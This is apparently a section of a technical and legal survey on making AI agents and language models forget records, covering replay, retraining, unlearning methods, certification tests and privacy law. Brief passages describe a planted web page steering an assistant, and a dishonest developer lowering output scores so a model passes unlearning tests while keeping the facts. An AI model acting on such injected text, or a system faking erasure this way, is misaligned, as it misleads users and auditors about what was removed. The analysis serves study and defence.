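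Cohen and colleagues prove that history-independent storage gives deletion as control, with the same ε and δ, if deleting a user leaves the contents as they would have been had that user never acted. They also show that machine unlearning is closely related to history independence. If the training data are the contents and the model is their physical layout, unlearning requires that the layout reveal nothing about deleted data. Godin and Lamontagne likewise prove that a service built only from history-independent parts meets their definition.

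These guarantees can fail if they cover only requests that users fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues describe a database that displays a long random code when it starts. If the first entry is that code, the database secretly keeps a record of everything afterwards. A user could trigger this by entering the code they see, but a test script written beforehand would almost certainly never do so. Real users react to what they see, and Mercuri and colleagues note that people may be more likely to ask for deletion after learning what a model decided about them. Chourasia and Shah find existing deletion methods inadequate when requests depend on earlier results. The proof for deletion as control therefore requires a version of history independence that holds against someone who chooses each request after seeing the last response.

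### From a trained model to an agent with a memory store

The definitions carry over if each part of training has a counterpart in the agent:

| Trained model | Agent with a memory store |
|---|---|
| Training data | Messages, tool results and other inputs, in order |
| Training | Running the agent on those inputs |
| Weights | Memory store and running state |
| Retraining without the record | Replay without the record |
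| Published model | Replies and actions |

The (ε, δ) inequality applies to any random outcome, including an agent's purchases as well as a model's weights. The choice between comparing whole states and comparing outputs is also the same for agents.

Stored messages are the easiest part of an agent to handle. Ginart and colleagues describe *lazy* methods, which do no work on the data until a question arrives. For example, a program that classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old ones can forget an old case by deleting it, and Guo and colleagues count this as removal with ε = 0. A memory store that holds only original messages and searches them by similarity works the same way. Deleting Monday's message and its embedding leaves the same messages the reference agent would have. After soft deletion, the search index may differ, but rebuilding it from the surviving messages removes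 the difference.

Summaries are harder because the agent writes them in advance. Deleting Monday's message doesn't turn Monday's summary into the one the reference agent would have written, so the condition for the history-independence proof fails. The operator has to rewrite the summary, and every later memory that used it, in the original order. Since a language model chooses its words partly at random, the operator only has to make each possible summary as likely as it would have been for the reference agent, not reproduce the same text.

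Nobody can calculate ε for a language model's whole state, so a tester has to estimate it from behaviour. If the reference agent buys from shop B 50% of the time, ε = 0.1 requires the real agent to stay between about 45.2% and 54.8%. Even if both agents bought from shop B in exactly 50% of their runs, a tester would need roughly 850 runs of each to be 95% confident that the gap is that small. Those runs would cover only one choice between two shops, and rare outputs such as a leaked code need far more. A tester can therefore show that a deletion failed much more easily than they can certify a small ε.

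### Users who would have said something else

Neither rule about what stays fixed fits an assistant's user well. Cohen and colleagues model a person who deletes everything and leaves, but someone who deletes Monday's message keeps talking to the assistant, and so is both Alice and part of the world that responds to her. Garg and colleagues let the silent user stand for just part of a person's data, provided that part doesn't influence anything else the person sends. No one can guarantee this for an assistant's user, who may remember Monday's message on Tuesday and write something different because of it.

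Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem using a service that gives each user a pseudonym computed from their real name with a secret key. A user registers, receives the pseudonym, and opens a second account under it. When the user deletes the first account, the service can still recover the real name from the second. The same problem arises if a user copies the assistant's advice to use shop B into a new chat. The software stores the copied advice as an original message, although it came from Monday's record.

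Approvals cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant proposed a kettle from shop B, and the user replied "Yes, order it". Without Monday's message, the assistant would have proposed shop A half the time. If the operator keeps the user's reply fixed, a reference agent that proposes shop A receives approval for a purchase the user would have refused. If the operator lets the user react to that proposal, the user would probably say "not from shop A", and the reference agent would learn the preference on Tuesday anyway. Its chance of choosing shop B for the next kettle could be 50% with the fixed reply and close to 90% if the user can react.

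Garg and colleagues' definition requires a match for every possible user, so they don't have to predict what any user would say. That works for a proof about software, but a tester with one agent and one user needs an actual reply from that user. The tester also needs actual results from tools. The receipt from shop B stays under the first rule because the shop really sent it, but it might not exist under the second. A new search for kettles would return today's prices instead of Tuesday's.

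Keeping later inputs fixed is the only rule an operator can apply from logs, and it is reasonable when a user merely regrets a message. It is riskier when the record was an attack. If a planted web page led the assistant to call shop A unreliable, and the user replied "All right, avoid it then", that reply stays in the reference agent's history, so the attack can still influence the agent through it. The operator can't tell from the logs whether the user would have said it anyway, but can find the user's replies to anything the record influenced and ask which ones the user still means.

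## Rebuilding an agent as if it had never seen the record

Once the operator has decided to keep later inputs fixed, they can build the reference agent by *replay*, which means restoring a state from before Monday's message arrived and running the later steps again without the message. Yao and colleagues worked out when replay produces exactly the reference agent and how much of a session the operator has to repeat.

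### A session as a series of steps

They describe a live session as a chain of states. At each step the agent receives one observation, such as a user's message or a tool result, and its running state changes:

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, Rₜ is the state after that step, and F is everything the model and its software do in between, with the weights fixed. T is the number of steps so far, and τ is the step at which the record arrived. The reference agent receives the same observations, except that the record is missing from step τ.

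Both agents start from the same state and receive the same observations before step τ, so their states are identical until then. The operator therefore already has the reference agent's first τ − 1 states from running the real agent. To return the KV cache to one of these states, the software only has to delete the entries computed after that state.

Every state from step τ onwards may have been influenced by the record, because each step reads the whole of the previous state. Lineage can show that a later memory was not influenced if the agent wrote it without the record or anything derived from it in its context, but a session that carries its whole transcript forward contains no such memories.

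So the operator restores the state just before step τ and reruns F on the cleaned observations. The first replayed step has the same starting state and input as the reference agent, so it produces the same next state. Each later step up to T then matches for the same reason.

### What replay costs

If a session has run for T steps and the record arrived at step τ, replay repeats T − τ + 1 steps. For a 200-step session in which the record arrived at step 150, that is 200 − 150 + 1 = 51 steps, counting both the 150th and the 200th. Starting again from the beginning would take 200. If the record had arrived at step 10, replay would take 191 steps and save only nine.

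Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can use fewer steps in the worst case if the operator can only read what the real session stored or run the agent forward. When the record has affected every later state, none of the states stored after step τ belongs to the reference agent, and each run of F advances that agent by only one step.

A model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text, so the replay software has it reread old replies that had nothing to do with the record instead of writing them again. In the experiments, though, the software received the information about which replies were unrelated. A real operator would need to identify them with an attribution tool like those in the section on lineage, and those tools make errors.

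### What the tests found

The experiments used 280 scripted sessions adapted from three public test suites. In each, the agent received a piece of information from memory or a tool and used it in an answer, and often in a summary or plan. Yao and colleagues then applied each method of forgetting to a copy of the same state. They built the reference agent by running the whole session without the information.

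| Method | Sessions that leaked, by suite | Distance from the reference agent's actions | Avoids the excluded provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Delete the stored record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Remove the source only | 39–94% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Blank out the exact words and rebuild | 0% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Remove the source and everything downstream | 0% | 0.22 | Not reported |
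| Replay | 0% | 0 | 32% |
| Full restart without the record | 0% | 0 | 32% |

The distance combines how often the agent chose a different tool with how much its instructions to the tool differed. The last column comes from a separate test with 30 sessions, in which a user told the agent to avoid one of two similar providers and later withdrew the instruction.

Deleting the stored record changed nothing, because the live session already held the information in other forms. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work perfectly on one suite only because the task there never called for the information. In every session the testers examined, at least one of six probes, such as a request to list what the agent remembered, recovered the information.

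The provider test is the most useful for someone choosing a method. After the testers removed the source, the agent still avoided the excluded provider 80% of the time, compared with 32% for the reference agent. No agent in this test stated the withdrawn reason, so a search of the outputs for the forbidden words would have passed every method in the table. Blanking out the exact words failed completely because the model had paraphrased the preference in its own summary. The avoidance rate fell to 35% only when the testers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words.

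Removing everything downstream stopped the leaks but left a gap like the one in case 3, so the agent still acted differently from the reference agent. Removing only the record's own stretch of the KV cache did worse: the information still leaked in up to 93% of sessions, and the agent's actions were further from the reference agent's (0.47) than with no removal (0.38 in that comparison).

Replay matched the reference agent word for word in all 450 samples that used the same random numbers. The proof guarantees this match, so the result is a check on the software. With fresh random numbers, the tests found no difference on four measures of behaviour, but Yao and colleagues accept that this does not show there is none.

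Restarting from the cached beginning of the session, as many servers already do, achieves most of replay's saving over a full restart. On average, replay recomputed 133 tokens, a restart that used the cache recomputed 202, and a full restart recomputed 1,235. The rest of replay's saving came from rereading unrelated replies, and it disappears if every later reply depends on the record. The sessions were also short and ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how long an operator would need to rebuild an assistant after months of work.

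### When replay's assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the model either picks its words deterministically or reuses the random numbers from the original run. With fresh random numbers, the operator gets one of the agents that might have existed without the record. That is enough for exact removal, which compares probabilities. But if the operator replays the session five times and keeps the agent it likes best, that choice skews the probabilities.

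Replay also assumes that the operator can reverse what the agent's tools did. A web search is harmless, since the software can return the logged result. For a checkout, the software only simulates the call, so the user does not receive a second kettle. But if the real assistant bought from shop B and the replayed one picks shop A, the rebuilt assistant remembers an order with shop A while a kettle from shop B is in the post. If the operator corrects this, the assistant has a record of an order that the reference agent never placed, so no state can both match the reference agent and describe the user's actual orders.

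Some recovery tools restore the environment well but do not try to reproduce the reference agent. *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent that has gone wrong return to a checkpoint, restoring both its context and its environment, such as files. Before going back, the agent writes a note on what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which hypotheses were false, and takes the note with it. This makes sense when the aim is to finish a task, but it defeats the purpose of erasure because the agent writes the note with the record in view.

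The assumption that later inputs would have been the same is the hardest to meet, and it already failed for the user's "Yes, order it". Yao and colleagues list human turns that would have differed as a limit of their guarantee, along with other messages that reveal the same fact. The proof still holds in these cases, but it applies to an agent whose user answers proposals the agent never made. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which also covers agents, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone who uses replay as a reference state which events it repeats and how they compare the two histories.

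### Retraining without the record

Replaying a session can't remove anything from the weights. They are part of F, so if the developer has trained the model on Monday's message, every replayed step uses a model trained on it. The developer has to restore the weights from before then and repeat the training without the message.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, an early way to reduce the retraining this requires, for much smaller models. The developer splits the training data into *shards* and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. Because each record is in only one shard, deleting it requires retraining only one model. The developer also feeds in each shard a slice at a time and saves the weights before each slice, so retraining can start just before the slice with the deleted record.

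With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. Sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards, by which point most shards need retraining.

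Yao and colleagues describe replay as the counterpart of SISA for a running agent, with time as the boundary that SISA has to create by splitting the data. Both methods are exact, but relative to different references. SISA's result has the same distribution as a set of 20 voting models trained without the record, but it would not match one large model trained on all the remaining data.

### A bit-for-bit match, and with what

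Abdullah X reached an exact match on one language model in *Unlearning at Scale* (August 2025, since revised). The training software takes examples in small batches and adjusts the weights after every few batches. It logs which examples were in each batch, the random seed, and the size of each adjustment. To forget some examples, it returns to a copy of the weights saved before any of them appeared and repeats the training from there. It replaces each forgotten example with a dummy that has no effect on the weights, so the other examples keep their original positions.

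In the largest test, the software repeated a stretch of further training on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out a random 5% of the examples. The result matched a separate run of the same plan in all 2,775,208,960 parameters and in the internal values needed to continue training. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a bug that affected both.

On a smaller model, Abdullah X also removed the forgotten examples and closed up the gaps, which is what most people would mean by training without the data. The weights came out different in all four tests. Closing the gaps moves later examples into different batches, which changes the random numbers used with them and can change how many adjustments the software makes. Even removing the examples from their batches without moving the others gave different weights. None of these models was faulty. They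 all trained on exactly the same remaining examples, so "the model trained without the record" describes every one of them.

An operator who claims an exact match therefore has to say which counterfactual the agent matches. The same choice comes up in a memory store. Suppose the software extracts facts from messages in groups of four. After deleting Monday's message, it can leave a group of three, or it can move the next message forward and change every group after it. Regrouping the messages could alter the wording of every later summary, including those about food. Yao and colleagues made the first kind of choice, since their reference agent still goes through step τ with only the record removed.

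Exactness did not make deletion cheap. Retraining has to start before the earliest forgotten example. If m examples are scattered at random through the training run, the expected share to repeat is roughly

m / (m + 1).

Replay has to start from the earliest deleted example, so with examples placed at random it covers, on average, half the training run for one example and 95% for 20. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training took 3,183. Likewise, if a user deletes 20 messages scattered at random over a year, an agent's operator should expect to replay about 95% of the year. If all 20 messages were from last night, the operator would need to replay only a day.

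The method also requires the developer to have logged the training and kept a suitable copy of the weights before anyone asked for a deletion. Abdullah X tested it on one graphics card at a time, with software and hardware held fixed, and only for further training of existing models. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips, where the order in which numbers are added can vary between runs.

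### Adjusting a model that nobody can retrain

Without such preparation, developers usually adjust the finished model. Some methods train it to give the unwanted answer a lower probability, while others train it to refuse or to spread its probability evenly over many answers. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that each method matches the reference model only if that model would also avoid the answer, refuse or spread its probability evenly.

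They prove how large the mismatch must be. Suppose the reference model gives some set of answers a total probability of ρ, and a method pushes that total down to α or less. If α is below ρ, the two models differ by at least

ρ − α

in the probability of some outcome. For instance, a model trained without the remark about shop A would still recommend shop B 50% of the time. A method that treats "shop B" as the forgotten answer and pushes it down to 10% creates a gap of at least 40 points, as large as the gap that the remark caused in the first place. If the developer instead suppresses only the exact words of the remark, paraphrases get through.

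Their own method, EASE, tries to estimate what the forgotten data added and subtract it. It uses two small helper models. One learns from the forgotten data and similar data that should stay, and the other learns only from the similar data. For each possible next word, the software computes

corrected score = full model's score − β₁ × first helper's score + β₂ × second helper's score,

where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the correction. On TOFU, a standard test in which models must forget facts about invented authors, EASE had the best overall score in five of six main settings. On questions that mixed forgotten and retained material, it leaked 22.2% less than an earlier method of the same type.

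EASE has the right goal but applies it only to outputs. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who steals the files can switch off the correction. One of its helpers has also been trained on the data someone wanted erased.

### What a tester can certify without a retrained model

Most developers have no retrained model to compare with. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested how much this matters. They taught small models two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained reference models for comparison on the same material without the set to forget. They then used various forgetting methods to make 820 candidate models across 45 combinations of model and random seed.

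Even with a reference, the usual comparison can mislead because it only tests whether the candidate and the reference respond alike to the sentences used in training. Candidates that did well on this test still retained facts they were meant to forget. On average, they gave reworded versions of those facts about 17 times the probability (a difference of 2.82 nats) that a model that had never learned them did.

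The best test that needed no reference compared the candidate's response to the facts it was supposed to forget with its response to made-up facts it had never been taught. The test rejected the original model, which had forgotten nothing, in all 45 combinations and accepted the retrained model in 44, so it is good at catching failures. But passing doesn't show that a method succeeded, because only 28% of the candidates that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

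This test can't reject any candidate if it uses too few comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to divide the eight facts into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. To reject one of 20 candidates at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of candidates, the test needs a p-value of 1/400 or lower. This small version passed all 820 candidates. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 ways to divide the facts, and the test rejected 498 candidates. Adding comparison facts takes almost no extra work, since nobody has to train a model on them.

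Yang and Yeung also tried fixed pass marks for how well a model kept the other facts and how it responded to relearning the forgotten ones. The retrained model itself passed the full set in only one of the 45 combinations, which shows that the marks were wrong. They then reset the marks to what the retrained model could achieve, allowing for the normal variation between retrained models. With the new marks, they could certify at least one candidate in 15 combinations and none in the other 30. A developer who doesn't have a retrained model can't set marks this way.

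A dishonest developer could do even better on these tests. Yang and Yeung took a model that knew all the facts and lowered the scores of the words in the answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 combinations, this model passed every test based on its outputs, including the comparison with the reference, even though a little further training would bring the answers back.

They prove, under stated assumptions, that a tester without the reference model can reliably pick a good candidate only if the observable evidence determines how much the reference model would know. TOFU doesn't meet this condition, because a model that never saw a particular author can guess a good deal from the style of the other entries. The test based on never-taught facts therefore rejected every candidate. Similarly, a tester who sees an assistant avoid shop A can't tell whether the behavior is left over from the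 erased record or comes from the flatmate's note without knowing what the reference agent would have been told.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Developers call the results of all these methods "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when someone specifies the data to forget and judges the result against a model retrained without it. They would call the rest suppression, editing or refusal, depending on what the method does.

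Their best example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer could make the model fail on those problems, and many current benchmarks would count that as forgetting. But the model might still be better at mathematics in general because of the solutions. A model retrained without them would lack whatever skill came from them, so the developer would have to remove that too. An instruction planted in an agent's memory raises the same problem, because the habit it created is what matters, not whether the agent can recite it.

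They take several objections seriously. They agree that for many products it is enough that nobody can retrieve the information, but say this is a different goal from erasure. If retraining a large model costs too much, they ask developers to name the best available substitute or claim less. A retrained model may also invent an answer, or give the right one because it learned it elsewhere. They accept both as normal consequences of removing data, which doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly or decline to answer.

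They also call it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee, and this seems the more realistic outcome. Xu and colleagues already use the word broadly in their survey, but they ask researchers to state what they changed, what they tested and which parts of the system they left out. These details are more useful to an operator than a rule about how to use the word "unlearning".

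A stricter name would not settle every case, because anyone using it would still have to say whether the match covers outputs or the whole state. Yoon and colleagues class corrections applied while a model is answering as filters, because the weights don't change. EASE is such a correction. Yet their definition lets a developer compare behaviour instead of weights, and a good enough filter could pass that comparison.

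### Information flowing back between store and weights

If an agent holds a record in both its store and its weights, erasing it from only one may not last. After the operator clears the store, the model can produce the information from its weights in a later conversation, and the software saves it as a new memory. After the developer clears the weights, a search can bring the information from the store into a conversation, and later training on that conversation can put it back in the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this *backflow* in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026).

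Their method first clears the store by blocking searches from returning the target memories and dealing with the memories derived from them. It then trains the model to respond to the forgotten items as a randomly initialised model would, while preserving its answers to other questions. They chose this order so that the training would not draw on memories that still contained the information.

The test used a medical model with 2,000 stored memories and 100 exam questions to forget. One measure was how well an attacker could tell the forgotten questions from ones the model had never trained on. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is only guessing.

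| What the method cleared | Attacker's score | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Store only | 0.621 | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights only | 0.583 | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 0.552 | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Clearing both worked best by the attacker's score, although most of the improvement came from clearing the weights. The accuracy figures suggest that the agent still differs from one that never saw the questions. Such an agent should score around 90% on them, about the same as on other unseen questions from the same exam. This one scores 73%, so someone who compared its scores on the two sets could guess which questions it was supposed to forget. The cause is probably the training target, a randomly initialised model, which has no medical knowledge, while the reference agent would have a lot.

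Xu and colleagues add in their survey that searches of the store returned none of the deleted items, but the agent could still answer most of the questions. This is unsurprising because medical knowledge comes from many sources. They also note that the experiment does not show whether the information remains absent over longer use or when several agents share a memory.

To rebuild such an agent exactly, an operator should first block the record in the store so that nobody trains on it again, then restore or retrain the model's weights, and only then replay the session. Replay uses the weights at every step, so replaying with weights that still contain the record could write it back into the new summaries.

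## Which standard privacy law requires

Many privacy laws let people demand that a company delete information about them. Legislators mostly had databases in mind, and the laws don't specify whether deletion means that the information can't be retrieved, that it no longer has any influence, or that the system is as it would have been if it had never received the information.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to the accessibility standard, but it defines personal data so broadly that an operator must also delete most derived memories. Orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) come closest to the causal standard. Neither requires an agent to match the reference agent, although some computer scientists have read the GDPR that way.

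### What Article 17 covers

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her". In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators coordinate their work, lists six grounds for requesting erasure, including that the company no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the company processed the data unlawfully. But a company may refuse for any of five reasons, such as a legal duty to keep the data or the need to defend a legal claim.

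A user who wants Monday's message erased would probably argue either that they withdraw consent or that the assistant no longer needs the message. Which argument applies depends on the operator's legal basis for storing it.

A person can ask an operator to erase any personal data about them, but the three standards apply to one record at a time. Suppose the user's flatmate had written to the assistant, "My flatmate never shops at A". This is a separate record from Monday's message, but it is about the user, who could ask the operator to erase it too. If the operator deleted only Monday's message and everything derived from it, it would meet all three standards for that record but still hold personal data covered by a wider request.

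Article 19 also requires the operator to tell each recipient of the information about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes "disproportionate effort". If the assistant told shop B that the user was avoiding shop A, the operator has to notify shop B. It doesn't have to find out what shop B did as a result, such as sending the user a discount code.

### Summaries and guesses about a person

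The GDPR defines "personal data" as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the information or where it came from.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked to see his exam script after failing. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An AI assistant's summary of a user resembles the examiner's comments, because someone else wrote it about the user and it affects how the assistant treats them.

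A later case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned opinions. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the auditors Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice of the EU held that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). A regulator therefore doesn't need to examine their content, purpose or effects separately. "Avoid shop A" is an opinion of this kind.

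The definition of personal data has limits. In 2014 the Court considered an official's notes on applications for Dutch residence permits and held that the facts about each applicant were personal data, but the official's legal analysis was not. If the assistant noted that shop A's refund terms breach consumer law, the note would probably fall outside the definition, even if the user's complaint had led the assistant to look up the terms.

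In the kettle example, the daily summary and the weekly profile both contain information about an identifiable user, so they are personal data. The plan to buy from shop B probably is too, since its purpose is to buy something for that user. The embeddings are also likely to be personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that information can relate to a person even in a machine-readable form that hides the connection.

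So an operator has to erase most derived memories even if no one proves that they came from Monday's message. Lineage still helps to find them, but whether Article 17 applies depends on whom each memory is about. Suppose the assistant learned from many users' complaints to check a shop's refund terms before buying, and it now does this for everyone. If Monday's message contributed to this habit, the causal standard would cover it, but Article 17 would not unless the habit still revealed something about the user.

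### Purchases already made

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. The assistant might have bought a kettle from shop A without Monday's message, but it bought one from shop B on Tuesday. If the user withdrew consent on Wednesday, the purchase remains lawful and the operator doesn't have to undo it. The operator may also have to keep the invoice for tax purposes.

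The protection covers only what happened before the withdrawal. Storage is processing under the GDPR, so an operator that still holds the summary on Thursday needs a legal basis for holding it then. It also needs a legal basis for using the summary to choose a toaster.

The operator has to stop using the data but can leave its past effects on other people in place. This is closer to Cohen and colleagues' definition, deletion as control, than to Garg and colleagues' standard, which is based on a world where the user never sent the message.

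### When a model counts as anonymous

A memory store usually holds text under a user's account, so it almost certainly contains personal data. Model weights are harder to classify. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model still contains the personal data in its training set, and the EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators have to decide case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

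- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The idea of the seeker comes from the GDPR's recital 26, a passage in the law's preamble that explains how to decide whether a person is identifiable. The recital refers to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by another person. Regulators should consider the cost and time of identifying someone, the available technology, and any other information the seeker might have. They should also consider people who were never meant to have access to the model.

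This is an accessibility test, since it depends on what a seeker could retrieve. A model could pass even if someone's data had changed its weights, as long as nobody could recover the data by reasonable means. The test is still demanding for a published model, because seekers include strangers who have the weights and can try any known attack. A developer can plan for less capable seekers if only its employees can use the model.

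A filter on the model's answers isn't enough against someone who has the weights. The EDPB accepts that such measures may reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but notes that they may not reduce the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model. It also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. Retrieval tests have the same weakness, because a better cue can recover what the test missed. The opinion requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant" but gives no number, so a developer whose model leaks a session token in one conversation out of 10,000 can't tell from the text whether the model meets the standard.

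In *SRB*, the Court of Justice also held that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. Data with names replaced by codes may not be personal for an outsider who can't identify anyone from it. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025), a commentary on the case, calls this a relative approach to data protection. This approach offers little help to the shopping assistant's operator, who knows whose account each memory belongs to. The Court assessed the agency's duty to inform people from the agency's own point of view when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

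### When a regulator can order a model erased

Regulators can go further if a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider less drastic remedies, such as retraining. It may also weigh the risk to the people concerned, how serious the breach is, how much data is involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

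The opinion also covers a developer that trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the developer can show that operating the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation and that the earlier breach should not affect it, though a regulator could still fine the developer for the training. The model may therefore keep whatever general skill it gained from the data, which neither the causal nor the counterfactual standard would allow. This outcome differs from an order to erase a model, which can look like an application of the causal standard because the data's role in making the model is the reason for the order.

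### Backups and proof of deletion

In 2025, 32 privacy regulators across Europe examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rated overall compliance as average in its report on the results.

Half of the regulators raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from them and waited for new backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, because organisations need intact backups after an attack. In that case they should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system they restore. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the report suggests that regulators may need to explain what this means for backups.

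Organisations also commonly anonymised data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. Some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which according to the report does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some people may not accept even proper anonymisation as erasure, because in the Nowak case, cited in the report, the Court of Justice described erased exam scripts as "destroyed". An operator that destroys the only key to an encrypted message has a better argument that it has erased the message, because nobody can read what remains.

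The report also recommends that organisations verify erasures and be able to demonstrate them. To do this, and to repeat deletions after restoring a backup, an operator has to keep some record of the request. The reference agent has no such record, so an operator that follows this advice can't meet the counterfactual standard for the whole system. The operator can, however, keep that record away from the agent.

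### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a package of changes, the digital omnibus, in November 2025, but it is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations will follow.

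The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The member states kept the existing wording, but according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report by a German trade site, part of the idea returns in a new article on coded data. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A contractor that processes data for someone else would always remain covered, so an operator could not avoid erasure by storing coded memories with an outside company.

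Another change would allow suppression in some cases where sensitive data, such as health information, ends up in training data by accident. According to KIberblick, the text requires a company that finds such data to delete it or, if deletion isn't technically possible, to stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), allowed suppression if deletion would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model.

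This would be an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data and would not change Article 17. It also would not apply to the sister's nut allergy, which the assistant keeps in its memory store on purpose. But it would be the clearest sign so far that EU legislators accept a filter where removing data from the weights is impractical.

The member states' text would also state that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. Users who never gave consent can't withdraw it to get their data erased. They would have to object, and a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. KIberblick reads the text as keeping the existing requirement to weigh the company's interest against the person's. *AI*, by the campaign group noyb, argues instead that the company's interest would win automatically, and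 that the safeguards mentioned in the new article would apply even without that article.

### California

California's privacy act gives residents a right to have a business delete personal information that it "has collected from the consumer". This right is narrower than the one in Article 17. The flatmate's message about the user did not come from the user, so the operator could keep it.

The wording also makes the status of inferences less clear. The act's definition of personal information includes inferences drawn to profile someone's preferences. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to the person on request, even if it generated them itself. But the right to see information covers what a business has collected *about* a person, while the right to delete covers what it has collected *from* them. A business would struggle to justify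 keeping the line "avoids shop A", which repeats what the user said. It could more plausibly argue that traits the model inferred, such as the lasting diagnoses that Zaman and Hoque found in ChatGPT's memories, are its own product.

There are also exceptions, such as one that lets a business keep information for internal uses reasonably in line with what the customer expects. An operator might argue that remembering preferences qualifies, but that argument is weak when the customer has just asked it to forget a preference.

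California's rules on backups are clearer than Europe's. State regulations require a business to erase the information permanently from its live systems, or to strip or aggregate it so that it no longer identifies anyone. For archives and backups, the business may delay this until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. In the second of the six cases, where only a sealed backup remains, the business therefore complies as long as the backup stays sealed. The act also lets a business keep a confidential record of deletion requests.

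A 2024 amendment, in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Like the EDPB's test, this one depends on whether the information can be accessed, but it assumes a less capable seeker because it refers to what a system can output, not what someone could extract from its weights.

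An operator could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the information. A user could reply that the model inside it is still capable of it, and that someone could remove the filter. The amendment doesn't settle this or specify whether a business has to retrain a model after a deletion request. It also lists encrypted files as a possible format for personal information, so an operator that destroys a key should be ready to show that nobody can link the remaining data to the user.

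### FTC orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Since 2019 several of its orders have required companies to delete algorithms as well as data.

The first involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. The company never answered the complaint, and the FTC ordered it to destroy that data along with any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data.

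In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, had similar terms.

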